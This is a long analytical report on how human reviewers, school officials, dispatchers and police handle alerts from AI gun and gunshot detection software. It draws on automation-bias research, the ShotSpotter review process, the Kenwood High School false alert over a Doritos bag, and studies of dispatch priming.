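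In the second experiment, 80 other students could open an image that showed whether the alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds away from another task that also earned them points. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. In the third experiment, each check took about 14 seconds, and most students still kept checking. A heavier workload did affect students' behaviour in the fourth experiment.

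These results are encouraging for human review, since a reviewer's job is to check alerts. But the students' check always gave the right answer, while a reviewer who checks a dark picture of a hand can still be wrong. The result on workload is worrying for gunshot detection, because reviewers are busiest on nights with fireworks, when a bang is least likely to be a shot.

### Airport screeners and explosives

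Airport screeners resemble gun reviewers more than students do, because they are professionals who judge imperfect pictures. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 screeners on simulated X-ray images. Software drew red frames around possible explosives, and the screeners decided whether each bag contained a threat. The table shows the three versions of the software, with figures from *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, the research centre that ran the study.

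| Version of the software | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Precision | Alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to systems then in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns look like the matching that Bliss and colleagues found, and CASRA links them to the cry-wolf effect. But the overall acceptance rate can't show whether screeners distrusted the software, because a perfect screener would also accept 30% of alarms if 30% were true.

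The kinds of alarms that screeners rejected are better evidence. With the first version, they cleared most of the false alarms, but also about half of the true alarms for bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonator of a complete bomb. Hügli and colleagues call this a strong cry-wolf effect. Distrust probably explains part of it, but bare explosives also often look like a harmless lump of organic material, so even a screener who had never seen a false alarm might have looked inside the red frame and found nothing suspicious. Someone reviewing a camera alert would have the same problem with a gun that covers only a few dark pixels.

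Real screeners have more reason to distrust the alarms than the screeners in the experiment did. A precision of 30% implies that about 9% of the simulated bags contained explosives. CASRA estimates that explosives appear in 1% to 2% of images at real checkpoints, including the fake ones that airports insert as tests. At those rates, only about 4% to 8% of the first version's alarms would be true.

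### Two field studies

Workers don't always follow the machine, even when they are supposed to. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. The tool labelled the riskiest cases "mandatory" investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. A technical fault made some scores wrong, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how staff handled the errors up to December 2017.

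Staff investigated 66% of the cases with a mandatory label, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They also caught some scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others.

This is good evidence that staff did not follow the labels blindly, although they still acted on more than half of the mistaken ones. Some of those decisions may have been right, because most of the scoring errors were small and a family just below the cutoff might well have needed a visit.

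The hotline staff also had information besides the faulty score. They had heard the call, could look up the family's records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A vendor's reviewer has only the picture or sound that the software has already judged, so we should expect that reviewer to catch fewer of the software's mistakes.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. Software analyzed the same emergency calls that dispatchers heard and issued an alert when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. A random half of these alerts appeared on the dispatcher's screen, and the rest stayed hidden.

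Dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they could see the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they couldn't. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial doesn't rule out a small benefit, since the researchers designed it to detect a difference of about ten percentage points. In 22 cases, the dispatcher saw a correct alert and still didn't recognize the arrest.

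Only 17.8% of the software's alerts were correct, so the dispatchers had good reason to be sceptical. If they had followed every alert, they would have recognized 54 more cardiac arrests, but the service would have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional cardiac arrest recognized. Sending an ambulance to somebody who has only fainted does little harm, so it is easier to defend than sending armed police on a false alert.

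Blomberg and colleagues excluded false alerts from the trial's main analysis, so the result doesn't answer the most important question for gun alerts, which is whether an alert made dispatchers more likely to treat a harmless call as an emergency.

Both studies concern software that is now several years old, and people may trust newer systems more. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists, suggests that some professionals don't. The radiologists used software that flags possible bleeding in the brain. Only 3.1% said they trusted it when it conflicted with their own first impression, and 18.5% said that false positives were rare enough to be acceptable. However, what people say about their trust may differ from what they do with a doubtful scan at the end of a shift.

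### Blame for overruling the machine

Legal liability gives radiologists a reason to go along with software even when they distrust it. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and other researchers asked mock jurors about a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the software had also missed the bleed, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

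In a 2026 follow-up, jurors judged a case in which the software had flagged a scan and the radiologist had wrongly cleared it. 75% of them found the radiologist at fault if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it twice (Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*). The patient's outcome was the same in both versions, so the jurors were evidently judging how much care the radiologist had taken.

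When both the software and the radiologist had missed a bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient. That share fell to a third among jurors who learned how often the software's all-clears were wrong, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

None of these experiments involved guns, but a reviewer who dismisses a gun alert is in much the same position as the radiologist. If a shooting followed, investigators could find the picture, the software's flag and the reviewer's decision to overrule it. A false alert can also lead to a lawsuit, as it did after Kenwood, but that is a greater risk to the company and the school district than to a reviewer who can point to the software's flag.

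People tend to avoid misses even when nobody will blame them, so blame would add to a caution they already have. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, students lost the same number of points for a miss as for a needless response. When 90% of alarms were true, many students responded without checking and accepted a 10% risk of a needless response. When 90% were false, students checked nearly all of them, even though ignoring them would have carried the same 10% risk of a mistake.

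### What gunshot reviewers hear and decide

ShotSpotter's reviewers have broad discretion. Local police and dispatchers judged the sounds until the company added its own reviewers in 2011. Paul Greene, a ShotSpotter employee, said at a 2013 court hearing that the system sometimes gave false positives because "it doesn't have an ear to listen". The company likes to hire former soldiers and police officers, who know firearms, and musicians, who may have a better ear.

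The Associated Press obtained the 19-page document that guides these reviewers. Its criteria include whether the sound has the rhythm of gunfire, whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether there is "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind". A compelling enough sound can override the other criteria.

Requiring reviewers to be certain may not prevent false alerts, because a feeling of certainty is a poor measure of accuracy. Reviewers also have less than a minute to decide. Robert Maher, a gunshot expert at Montana State University, told the Associated Press that some recordings are just a series of pings and "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot". Other experts told the AP that the time limit could encourage reviewers to choose gunfire when they are unsure.

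According to the company, reviewers disagree with the software about 10% of the time, which rules out complete automation bias, where they would never disagree. The figure doesn't show whether they overrule the software in the right cases, or how often they change a label from noise to gunfire rather than the reverse. A change to gunfire sends police to a place where the software alone would not have sent them.

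Chicago prosecutors charged Michael Williams with murdering a man in Williams's car in 2020. According to evidence from pretrial hearings, the gunshot detection software had classified the sound as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer quickly relabelled it as a gunshot. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method*, written by the head of forensic science at the Cook County Public Defender's Office, adds that no witness implicated Williams and that police found no motive.

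The reviewer may well have been right about the sound, since somebody had shot the man. In that case, the software's 98% was badly wrong, and the reviewer corrected it. But even a perfect reviewer could have determined only whether the noise was a gunshot, not who fired the gun.

The case also shows that reviewers receive some sounds the software has classified as harmless, although ShotSpotter said in a court complaint that the software filters out likely fireworks before review.

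Employees also change the recorded location of a shooting or the number of shots after the first review, on request, according to KTVZ's *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence*. These changes need more caution than the first review, because the person asking may already have a theory of what happened. If the employee knows that theory, the new result is no longer independent evidence for it.

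The company says data from millions of incidents prove the value of human review, but nobody can tell whether they do without knowing what made each sound. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist, asked whether the system and a reviewer together would outperform the system alone, and said he didn't know. He had worked on a 2022 study in which every human listener was worse at identifying voices than a voice-recognition system. That result may not apply to gunshots, but a controlled test could answer Morrison's question by comparing the software's judgments of known sounds with the reviewers' final ones.

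### What camera reviewers forward

Less is public about the people who check gun-camera alerts, but Omnilert's reviewers dismissed 96% of the software's flags from Baltimore County, so they clearly didn't accept whatever it showed them. Automation bias could still affect their judgment of the hardest pictures, such as the one from Kenwood, which they forwarded.

Fewer than 1% of the alerts the reviewers forwarded required police. If the reviewers followed the cost rule and judged the probabilities correctly, they forwarded at least some pictures with less than a 1% chance of a dangerous gun. That would mean they treated a missed gun as more than 99 times as bad as a false alert.

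But reviewers might also have overestimated the chance of a gun because they forgot how rare guns are. Or they may have seen their task as deciding whether an object looked like a gun, and left the school to judge the danger. The counts don't show which explanation is right, or whether there was a cry-wolf effect, because nobody knows how many real guns the reviewers dismissed.

### When police must answer every alert

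Distrust can reduce the number of police responses only if someone is free to ignore an alert. New York police sent officers to all 940 ShotSpotter alerts they received in June 2023, so the number of responses did not depend on whether dispatchers and officers believed the alerts. If they had behaved like the students in Bliss's experiments, they would have skipped most of them.

Even under such a rule, a long run of false alerts may lead officers to drive to the scene more slowly or search less carefully. An officer who expects to find nothing might overlook a shell casing, and the alert would be recorded as unconfirmed, giving the next officer even less reason to search. The New York figures work out to an average of about 31 minutes at the scene of each alert that police didn't confirm, so officers don't appear to have left at once, but time at the scene is only a rough guide to how carefully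 they searched.

CASRA recommends a rule of this kind for airports. If fewer than half of the alarms are true, it advises managers to have screeners send every flagged bag for a second check, so that screeners can't ignore the true alarms. In the second check, staff swab the bag for traces of explosives or open it. CASRA considers this feasible without extra staff if the software flags about 5% of bags.

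In New York, police must send a patrol car with armed officers to any gunshot alert that passes the vendor's review. This rule prevents police from ignoring a real shooting, but it also prevents a dispatcher with good reasons for doubt from holding back a response. The vendor's reviewer is therefore the last person who can decide that nobody needs to go, despite having heard a few seconds of sound and knowing little else about the street.

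## The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Local officials in Baltimore County, unlike those in New York, can decide that an alert needs no police response. On October 20, 2025, they correctly made that decision within two minutes of an alert from Kenwood High School. Armed officers still arrived 17 minutes later because the principal had separately reported the alert to the police.

### From 7:04 to 7:23 p.m.

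Taki Allen, 16, and three friends were waiting outside the school for a ride home after football practice. The sun had set about forty minutes earlier. Allen was holding a bag of Doritos when the camera software flagged his hand, and Omnilert's staff forwarded the picture to the school district. The times in the table come from Baltimore County Public Schools.

| Time | What happened | Who knew of the cancellation | Who could have stopped the response |
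|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04 | Fifteen people receive the alert | Nobody, since the alert was still active | Omnilert's reviewers, before they forwarded it |
| 7:05–7:06 | Three officials review the picture and cancel the alert | The three officials | The three officials, who did what the rules required |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the precinct | The three officials and anyone who had read the notice, but not the principal, by her own account | The principal or the officer, by checking the alert's status |
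| 7:17–7:23 | Police drive to the school | The same people, but not the officers on their way | Anyone at the precinct who asked where the report came from |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | The same people | The officers at the scene |

Two of the officials who cancelled the alert, the executive director of school safety and a safety manager, worked for the school district. The third was the county police department's Maryland Safe Schools Facilitator, apparently the police sergeant mentioned in the students' lawsuit. So 11 minutes before anyone called the precinct, a member of the police department knew there was no gun.

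Other police employees could also have known about the cancellation. Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for the police department, and the district says it sends out cancellations as well as alerts. But a notice on their phones doesn't help a precinct that is answering a call unless one of them is involved in the response.

Under the district's rules, the three officials had nothing more to do. They could have phoned the principal to say the alert was false, but the district receives thousands of these alerts, and before that evening a call about each one would have seemed pointless.

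The principal had 11 minutes to notice the cancellation. She opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image, according to the state inspector general's findings as reported by The Banner. She told investigators that she watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoke to the police, and noticed the cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

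Those 11 quiet minutes were also a clue, because the safety office would have called the police long before 7:17 if it had judged the alert to be real. But to someone who hasn't read the cancellation, a cancelled alert looks the same as one nobody has dealt with, because in both cases nobody calls and nobody comes. A principal who couldn't reach the safety staff might well have thought she was the only person acting on it.

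Another check was missing because it was evening. During school hours, a school resource officer is usually in or near the building and can go and look. That evening, the officer called the local precinct instead. A call to the safety office would have settled the matter, but the district's timeline doesn't mention one.

The students say in their lawsuit that six police cars had surrounded them by 7:21, two minutes before the district says the first officer arrived. Either way, there were only four to six minutes to catch the mistake between the principal's report and the arrival of the police. By then the flagged object was out of sight. Allen told a reporter that he had put the bag in his pocket when he finished eating (Griffin, 2025).

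### What the inspector general found

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated complaints from several people that the district's AI system was ineffective and targeted disadvantaged students and students of colour. The office sent its findings to the superintendent in November 2025.

It found that a person who looked at the image on a phone and zoomed in on Allen's hand could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. This is an unfortunate flaw in a gun alert, because people naturally enlarge a doubtful picture, and the recipients who did so were more likely to miss the cancellation.

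The district told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the software went live. The investigators could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alert system and had given no individual training. The district therefore couldn't show that the principal had learned what to do, or not do, with an alert that she received for information only.

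Matthews adds that investigators found weaknesses in the school's procedures that let cancelled alerts reach the police as possible active threats. The district responded that the report "affirms" its own review. The report does affirm the timeline, but the district's public account in October did not mention the problem with the phone display or the missing training records. The district agreed to adopt the office's recommendations, which include reconsidering how many people receive alerts.

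The office also concluded that the software had flagged Allen because of the movement, position and angle of his hand, not because it mistook "a single blue potato chip bag" for a threat. He was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly past his fingers at a slight angle. Matthews said the object's reflective surface also contributed. Omnilert's spokesman similarly blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it.

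This finding corrects the popular story that the software can't tell a gun from a snack, but it isn't much of a defence. If a hand at a certain angle can set off the software, a phone or a wallet might too. The district had warned families not to let students bring objects that look like weapons, but such a warning wouldn't have helped Allen, because nobody would think a bag of chips looks like a weapon.

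### The disagreement about bias

The inspector general's office found that the software "did not show any bias", because it examines moving objects and doesn't consider a person's race or gender. Allen and his three friends are Black, and Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, said the next day that he still believed racial bias had played a part. Davis doubted that the technology was suitable for use on Black people, especially those with dark skin, and questioned whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white.

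The office's reasoning doesn't fully answer Davis's doubt about the technology. Software can make more mistakes about one racial group without receiving information about race. It might have more trouble telling a dark hand from a dark object in poor light. Education Week's *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (2025), an opinion piece, points to the higher error rates of facial recognition for people with darker skin. That is weak evidence about Omnilert's software, which looks for guns and doesn't identify faces, but it is a reason to test the software for the same problem.

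One picture of one student can't show whether the software is biased, but testing for bias would be fairly easy. People with different skin tones could hold the same phones, bags and replica guns in front of the same cameras at different times of day. The company could also compare the people in the many thousands of harmless pictures its software has flagged in Baltimore County with the people who normally pass those cameras.

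Davis's question about the principal concerns a person's decision, so examining the software can't answer it. The Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy group in Maryland, blamed biased decisions by school administrators. It noted that Black students make up 39% of the district's students but receive 62% of its suspensions. A gap that large makes the suspicion of bias reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the principal reported this alert. It would help to know how principals handled other alerts, and whether that depended on who was in the picture.

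### What the students allege

The four students filed *Allen v. Omnilert* in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County on November 17, 2026. They are suing the company, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials, including the principal. *Omnilert Litigation* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law) describes the main claims as an unlawful stop and search by the police, inadequate procedures at the school district, and negligence by Omnilert. No court has ruled on any of them. *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company, the police and the district have declined to discuss the case, although Omnilert said it was "truly sorry for the fear" the students and their families had experienced.

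Several of the best-known details of the case, including the software's 90% score for the picture, come from this complaint and not from the inspector general. The score may have made the alert more convincing, but three officials still rejected the picture almost at once.

The students allege that the school resource officer forwarded the principal's screenshot to the police. The district says only that the principal contacted the officer and reported the alert. Allen gave the students' version some earlier support when he said, within two days of the incident, that police had shown him the image. Officers at the scene evidently had it by the end of the stop. If they had it before they set out, someone at the police department could have seen what the three officials had seen.

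The complaint says that the principal took no steps to find out whether the alert was still active, according to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn* (2026), but she told the inspector general's office that she had tried to contact safety staff. Phone records should show whether she did, and whether it was before or after she reported the alert.

According to Simpson's account of the complaint, eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and their backpacks. The first news reports described only Allen's handcuffing, but the Public Justice Center wrote eight days after the incident that police had detained other students at gunpoint too. Body camera footage of the stop should allow the court to establish who was handcuffed. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) includes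 stills from that footage.

After the searches, one officer allegedly explained, "It's the Omnilert." Others complained about "stupid AI cameras". If these quotations are accurate, at least one officer knew by then that the report had come from the software. The timing matters because an officer who knew this on the way to the school could have asked, before the search, whether the alert was still active.

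The complaint also quotes a text message that the principal later sent colleagues, saying that the school resource officer "had patrol car roll through", followed by laughing emojis. The students' lawyers say she was making light of what happened. The message may also show that she knew little about it. If she believed that a single car had driven past the school, she probably had not meant to send officers with drawn guns to a group of teenagers. But she might also have been playing the incident down.

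### How the cancellation got lost

The alert and its cancellation arrived as separate text messages, so recipients had to read both and connect them to know that the alert was false. The principal went from the text message to the video, then to an enlarged image and, if the complaint is right, to a screenshot, and each step took her further from the cancellation. The school resource officer reported the alert by phone, and the first patrol officer went to the school to look for "a suspicious person with a weapon". The safety office could send a notice to everyone on its list, but it couldn't attach one to a screenshot or a phone call. Even if it had cancelled the alert again at 7:18, the officers in the cars would not have heard about it.

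It takes only one person to start a police response, but everyone with a copy of the alert has to know about a cancellation for it to work reliably. This makes long lists of recipients risky even if nearly all of them are careful. Leaving out the three officials who cancelled the alert, 12 people had a copy of the Kenwood alert. If the district's "thousands" of alerts came to 2,000 and each went to 12 such people, they received 24,000 copies in about two years. Suppose that 1% of recipients miss a cancellation and that 1% of those who miss it contact the police. The expected number of mistaken reports is:

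24,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2.4

These percentages are invented, and other alerts may have gone to fewer people. But the example shows that a district could expect a case like Kenwood every year or so even if only one in every 10,000 copies caused trouble. Better training would lower both percentages, and a shorter list of recipients would reduce the number of copies.

The district considered most of these copies harmless because it sent them "for awareness purposes". That description doesn't easily fit a picture of an apparent gunman. There is a good argument for warning a principal immediately, since in a real attack two minutes could be enough time to lock the doors and move students away from the windows. But a principal who is warned early enough to act will sometimes do so, and so needs to know as soon as the warning is withdrawn. If the district didn't want principals to act, it had no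 reason to send them the picture before the safety office had finished reviewing it.

The principal could also contact the police without going through the safety office. The office decides whether to call them about an Omnilert alert, but any principal who thinks there is a gun at school can contact the school resource officer, and few people would want to forbid that. Cancelling the alert meant only that the safety office would not call. Since the office had never called the police about the alert, the police had no open incident to close, and the principal's report looked new to them.

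District officials seemed unsure which rule applied. Two days after the incident, a spokesperson said the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school resource officer, according to Griffin. Six days later, the district and the police promised to ensure that staff "fully understand and follow established protocols", and said administrators with concerns would contact the safety director or the executive director of schools. Both statements make sense if there were two protocols, one for a suspected gun and one for an Omnilert alert, and nobody had decided which applied when an Omnilert alert led someone to suspect a gun.

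The district had a review procedure, and the reviewers followed it here and got the right answer. The students' complaint therefore goes too far in saying that the district introduced the software with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". But the procedure evidently didn't make clear what the other recipients should do, and the inspector general's findings support that narrower criticism.

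The principal's report was the decisive mistake, since the police would not have come without it. She would not have made it if she had read one more text message, but the phone display made that message easy to miss, and she heard nothing to reassure her during the 11 minutes of silence. She was afraid of ignoring a real gun, the same fear that leads reviewers to forward doubtful pictures. After she made the report, only the police could have corrected it, and they had no particular reason to doubt a school principal.

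### Did the system work as designed?

Omnilert and the district both said the technology had worked as intended. According to Matthews, the company means that its software detected a possible threat and that the alert then went to people for review. In that sense the claim is true. The company employs reviewers because it expects some false flags.

But when Omnilert (2023) announced the Baltimore County project, it described its product as the only one that detected guns and also had people verify the alerts, switched on safety systems and notified anyone in danger. At Kenwood, verification and notification both went wrong.

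The company's spokesman said its staff had "verified" the image because it closely resembled a gun. The reviewers did their job if verifying means checking for a resemblance, but a school that pays for human verification would probably expect them to judge whether the object is a gun, and they got that wrong. An alert labelled "verified" is also likely to alarm a principal more than one labelled "possible".

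The alert arrived promptly, but the principal missed the cancellation, and investigators thought the way messages appeared on a phone could cause this. Omnilert and the district share the responsibility. The messages came from Omnilert's system, but the district had not required staff to use the company's app, which was apparently already available. The inspector general's office recommended that staff use the app instead of text messages so that everyone would see alerts in the same format.

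The Education Week piece argues that if pointing guns at a child with a snack counts as success, we must question these systems. Omnilert could fairly answer that it neither called the police nor drew a gun, but the district can't give that answer, because it designed the procedure that connected the software to the school and the police. The system as a whole failed by the district's own description of that procedure, which says that after a cancellation, "no further law enforcement or safety action is taken".

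### The search at Parkville High School

Eighteen days later, on November 7, 2025, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, in the same district, according to the AI Incident Database's *Parkville High School*. Police arrived at about 5 p.m., and a police supervisor requested a search of the property "out of an abundance of caution", according to the principal's message to families, quoted in Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025). Students were moved to a safe area and supervised by adults while officers searched the school. The officers found no weapon and normal activities resumed, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

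Neither news report describes officers handcuffing students or pointing guns at them. The search was a much larger operation than the stop at Kenwood, but it seems to have been far less frightening for individual students, because the police treated them as people to protect while looking for a gun.

Police may have handcuffed nobody at Parkville because they had less information than at Kenwood. The Kenwood alert showed a particular boy at a particular spot outside the school. Officers who search a whole property probably don't know where the suspect is, and perhaps not who it is. If police had had a clear picture of a student on a bench, the evening at Parkville might have gone differently. The lessons of Kenwood are another possible explanation, as the district had held a safety meeting for staff on November 5.

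The two cases may also differ in what the police knew. If the safety office validated the Parkville alert, its reviewers made the mistake they had avoided at Kenwood, and the police were right to come. If the office cancelled it, a supervisor who knew this may have decided that a search was still worthwhile. That supervisor could at least have weighed the cancellation against the risk of being wrong. At Kenwood, the people who sent the police didn't know about the cancellation, so nobody decided to overrule the three officials.

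## What dispatchers pass on and how officers act on it

Officers on their way to a call usually know only what a dispatcher has sent them, which at Kenwood was a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Dispatchers shorten every report, and although most of what they cut doesn't matter, they can easily cut the reasons to doubt it too. This matters because officers who expect a gun are more likely to mistake a phone for one.

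### From a phone call to a radio message

When someone calls 911, the call-taker asks about the "five Ws", as listed by Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropy: who, what, where, when and weapons. The list doesn't include how the caller knows. Gillooly, who studies policing and has worked as a call-taker, writes in *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public* (2020) that the profession's model policies don't explain how to handle a caller who is unsure.

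The call-taker then chooses an incident code. Columbus, Ohio, has nearly 130 codes, each with a preset priority from 1 to 5, according to Pandey's *Coding Bias* (2024). "Person with a gun" has priority 1 or 2, so dispatchers try to send the nearest officers at once. The code requires at least two officers, one of them trained to use a rifle or shotgun, as well as a sergeant and a helicopter. A suicide attempt requires two officers, one with crisis training. For a priority 4 call, dispatchers have an hour to send an officer.

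Schafer, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Gatekeeping Justice*, found preset responses at three other dispatch operations, in Louisiana, Missouri and South Carolina. Call-takers fill in fixed-choice fields and can add notes, but the software bases the response on the call's classification. A note that the caller isn't sure about the gun therefore doesn't change who is sent unless someone also picks a less serious code or overrides the preset response.

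Call-takers often have only seconds to decide whether there is a gun, whether it is real and whether anyone is threatening people with it. In Columbus, these decisions seem to depend partly on race. Pandey used a language model to group calls with similar written summaries and compared calls from the same police precinct. In domestic conflicts with a possible gun, staff were 9.6 percentage points more likely to choose the code "person with a gun" when the person involved was non-white or Hispanic, an increase of about a third. In mental health crises, the difference was 6.2 points. The study is a preliminary draft, and calls with similar summaries may have sounded different on the phone. A gap of this size still matters, because the code determines how many armed officers go.

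Finally, a dispatcher reads a version of the report over the radio. It has to be brief because many officers and dispatchers share the channel.

### What gets left out

Gillooly's main example is the arrest of Henry Louis Gates Jr., a Black Harvard professor, at his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in July 2009. Gates had returned from a trip, found the front door jammed and pushed it open with his driver's help. A witness told the call-taker that two men had forced their way in. She mentioned their suitcases and said twice that they might live there. When the call-taker asked whether they were breaking in, the witness said she had no idea.

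The dispatcher then sent police to a possible "B and E" (breaking and entering) in progress, saying that two suspects had "barged" in and had suitcases. The caller had mentioned the suitcases as a hint that the men might live there, but the dispatcher made them part of the suspects' description. Sergeant James Crowley drove the wrong way down a one-way street to get there. An officer asked for the caller to come to the front door, apparently believing she was inside the house with the burglars.

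In 2014, a caller in Cleveland reported someone with a gun in a park but said the gun was "probably fake" and the person probably a juvenile. The responding officer heard neither caution, and within seconds of arriving he shot and killed 12-year-old Tamir Rice, who had an airsoft pistol. *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac) quotes part of what the dispatcher did pass on.

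| Place | What someone earlier in the chain knew | What officers heard |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 2009 | Two men with suitcases had forced a door and might live there | Two suspects, possible break-in in progress |
| Cleveland, 2014 | The gun was probably fake, and the person holding it probably a juvenile | A Black male on the swings, pointing a gun at people |
| Kenwood, 2025 | Software had flagged a picture, and three officials had cancelled the alert | A suspicious person with a weapon |

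Officers in these cases lacked different information. In Cambridge, they didn't know where the caller was standing or how little she had been willing to infer. The dispatch kept the word "possible", but that word can describe a caller who is nearly certain or one who has no idea. At Kenwood, officers didn't know where the report came from or what the check had found. Telling them the software's misleading score of 90% would probably have made things worse.

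Gunshot alerts lose less information before they reach officers, because many officers receive them directly on their phones and know that they come from sensors. But in New York, officers can't tell a doubtful alert from a clear one, because the department asked the company not to send alerts of "probable gunfire".

Some of the exaggeration is deliberate or at least predictable. Johnson and colleagues report that callers sometimes invent a weapon to make the police come faster. According to Gillooly, call-takers are taught that sending too many officers is a far smaller mistake than sending too few. In older studies that Gillooly cites, officers downgraded 20% to 40% of crime calls from some call centres once they arrived. Gillooly suggests adding a box to the dispatch software for call-takers to tick when a caller is very unsure.

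### How a call-taker's judgment affects officers

The Gates case can't show whether a calmer message would have led to a calmer visit. Gillooly (2022), in *Lights and Sirens*, looked for that effect in 20,764 calls about mental health crises and public assaults at a dispatch centre in south-east Michigan. The centre assigned calls more or less at random, so call-takers received much the same mix, yet some classified far more calls as high priority than others did. Gillooly used these differences to separate the effect of the priority code from the effect of the incident's seriousness.

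A high-priority code from the call-taker made officers at the scene about 42 percentage points more likely to code the incident as high priority themselves. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024), a US policy organization, summarizes the results as a sixfold increase for mental health calls and a twofold increase for assaults. These effects apply to calls that some call-takers would rate as urgent and others wouldn't. That excludes a report of a person with a weapon, which almost anyone would rate as urgent, but it might include an honest description of an unconfirmed software flag.

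The outcome in this study was also a code, and officers may keep the dispatcher's code just to avoid typing a new one. *Personnel Economics in Policing* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, used the random assignment of call-takers to study arrests instead. Police were 37.7% more likely to make an arrest when the call-taker had judged the call to be risky. Misdemeanour arrests at borderline calls were 14.9 percentage points less likely to lead to a conviction, which suggests labelling a call risky led to some arrests on weak grounds. The call-taker's judgment had a negligible effect on more experienced officers.

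The dissertation also found that sending one more officer raised the likelihood of an arrest by 24%. A gun code could therefore affect a stop both by making officers expect more danger and by bringing more of them. Neither study measured the code's effect on the use of force.

### Taylor's experiment on dispatch priming

In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (Police Quarterly, 2019), Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested how information from dispatchers affects officers' decisions to shoot. "Priming" means that earlier information influences how someone responds to a later event. The experiment involved 306 active officers from 18 agencies in two states. Most were male patrol officers, and they averaged 11 years on the job, according to Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*.

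Each officer stood alone with a laser pistol in front of a simulator screen and heard a dispatch call about a possible trespasser, a white man walking around a house and looking in the windows. About a third of the officers heard nothing more. Another third heard an update that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the rest heard that he appeared to be talking on a cell phone.

The screen then showed a man facing the officer with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds, he quickly pulled out his right hand and pointed either a phone or a handgun at the officer. Taylor randomly assigned the dispatch messages and videos and counted any shot at the man with the phone as an error.

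| Update on the way | Officers who shot the man with the phone | Officers who shot the man with the gun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 100% |
| "Appears to be talking on a cell phone" | 6% | 100% |
| "Appears to be holding a gun" | 62% | 100% |

If the groups were of equal size, each figure for the phone comes from about 50 officers and has a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points. The difference between 28% and 62% is too large to attribute to chance. Every officer shot the armed man, whether or not they had heard about a gun. But Taylor informally observed that officers who had heard about a phone shot much later when the man pulled out a gun. Such a delay could be fatal for an officer facing a real gun.

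Afterwards, officers usually explained their decision by how the man had moved his hand. None mentioned the dispatch message, Taylor told Inlander's *Study*. An investigator who only asked officers why they had fired would therefore probably miss the message's influence.

Taylor attributes the errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief and overlook what doesn't. That may be right, but officers could make the same errors without being irrational. In the experiment, the man was as likely to have a phone as a gun whatever the dispatcher said, so the update didn't help officers predict which he had. On a real call, a report of a gun is evidence of a gun, so an officer who hears one can reasonably need less additional evidence. The harm comes from giving a report more weight than its source deserves, and an officer who doesn't know the source can't avoid that.

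These percentages don't predict how often police would shoot someone after a false alert. Taylor designed the encounter to be difficult, with hidden hands and a phone pointed like a weapon. Officers at a real scene may have colleagues, cover and time to give orders. At Kenwood, several officers allegedly drew their guns, but nobody fired. The experiment also had no group that heard about a gun and then heard a correction, so it can't show how much a late cancellation would help.

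Officers also shoot people by mistake when no one has reported a gun, as 28% of the officers with no update did. In 2016, police in El Cajon, California, answered a call about a man who was walking in traffic and "not acting like himself". One of them shot Alfred Olango, who had pulled a vaping device from his pocket and pointed it at an officer. In *“Engineering Resilience” Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions* (2021), Taylor notes that Los Angeles police classified 30 of their 211 shooting incidents from 2013 to 2017 as mistakes of this general kind.

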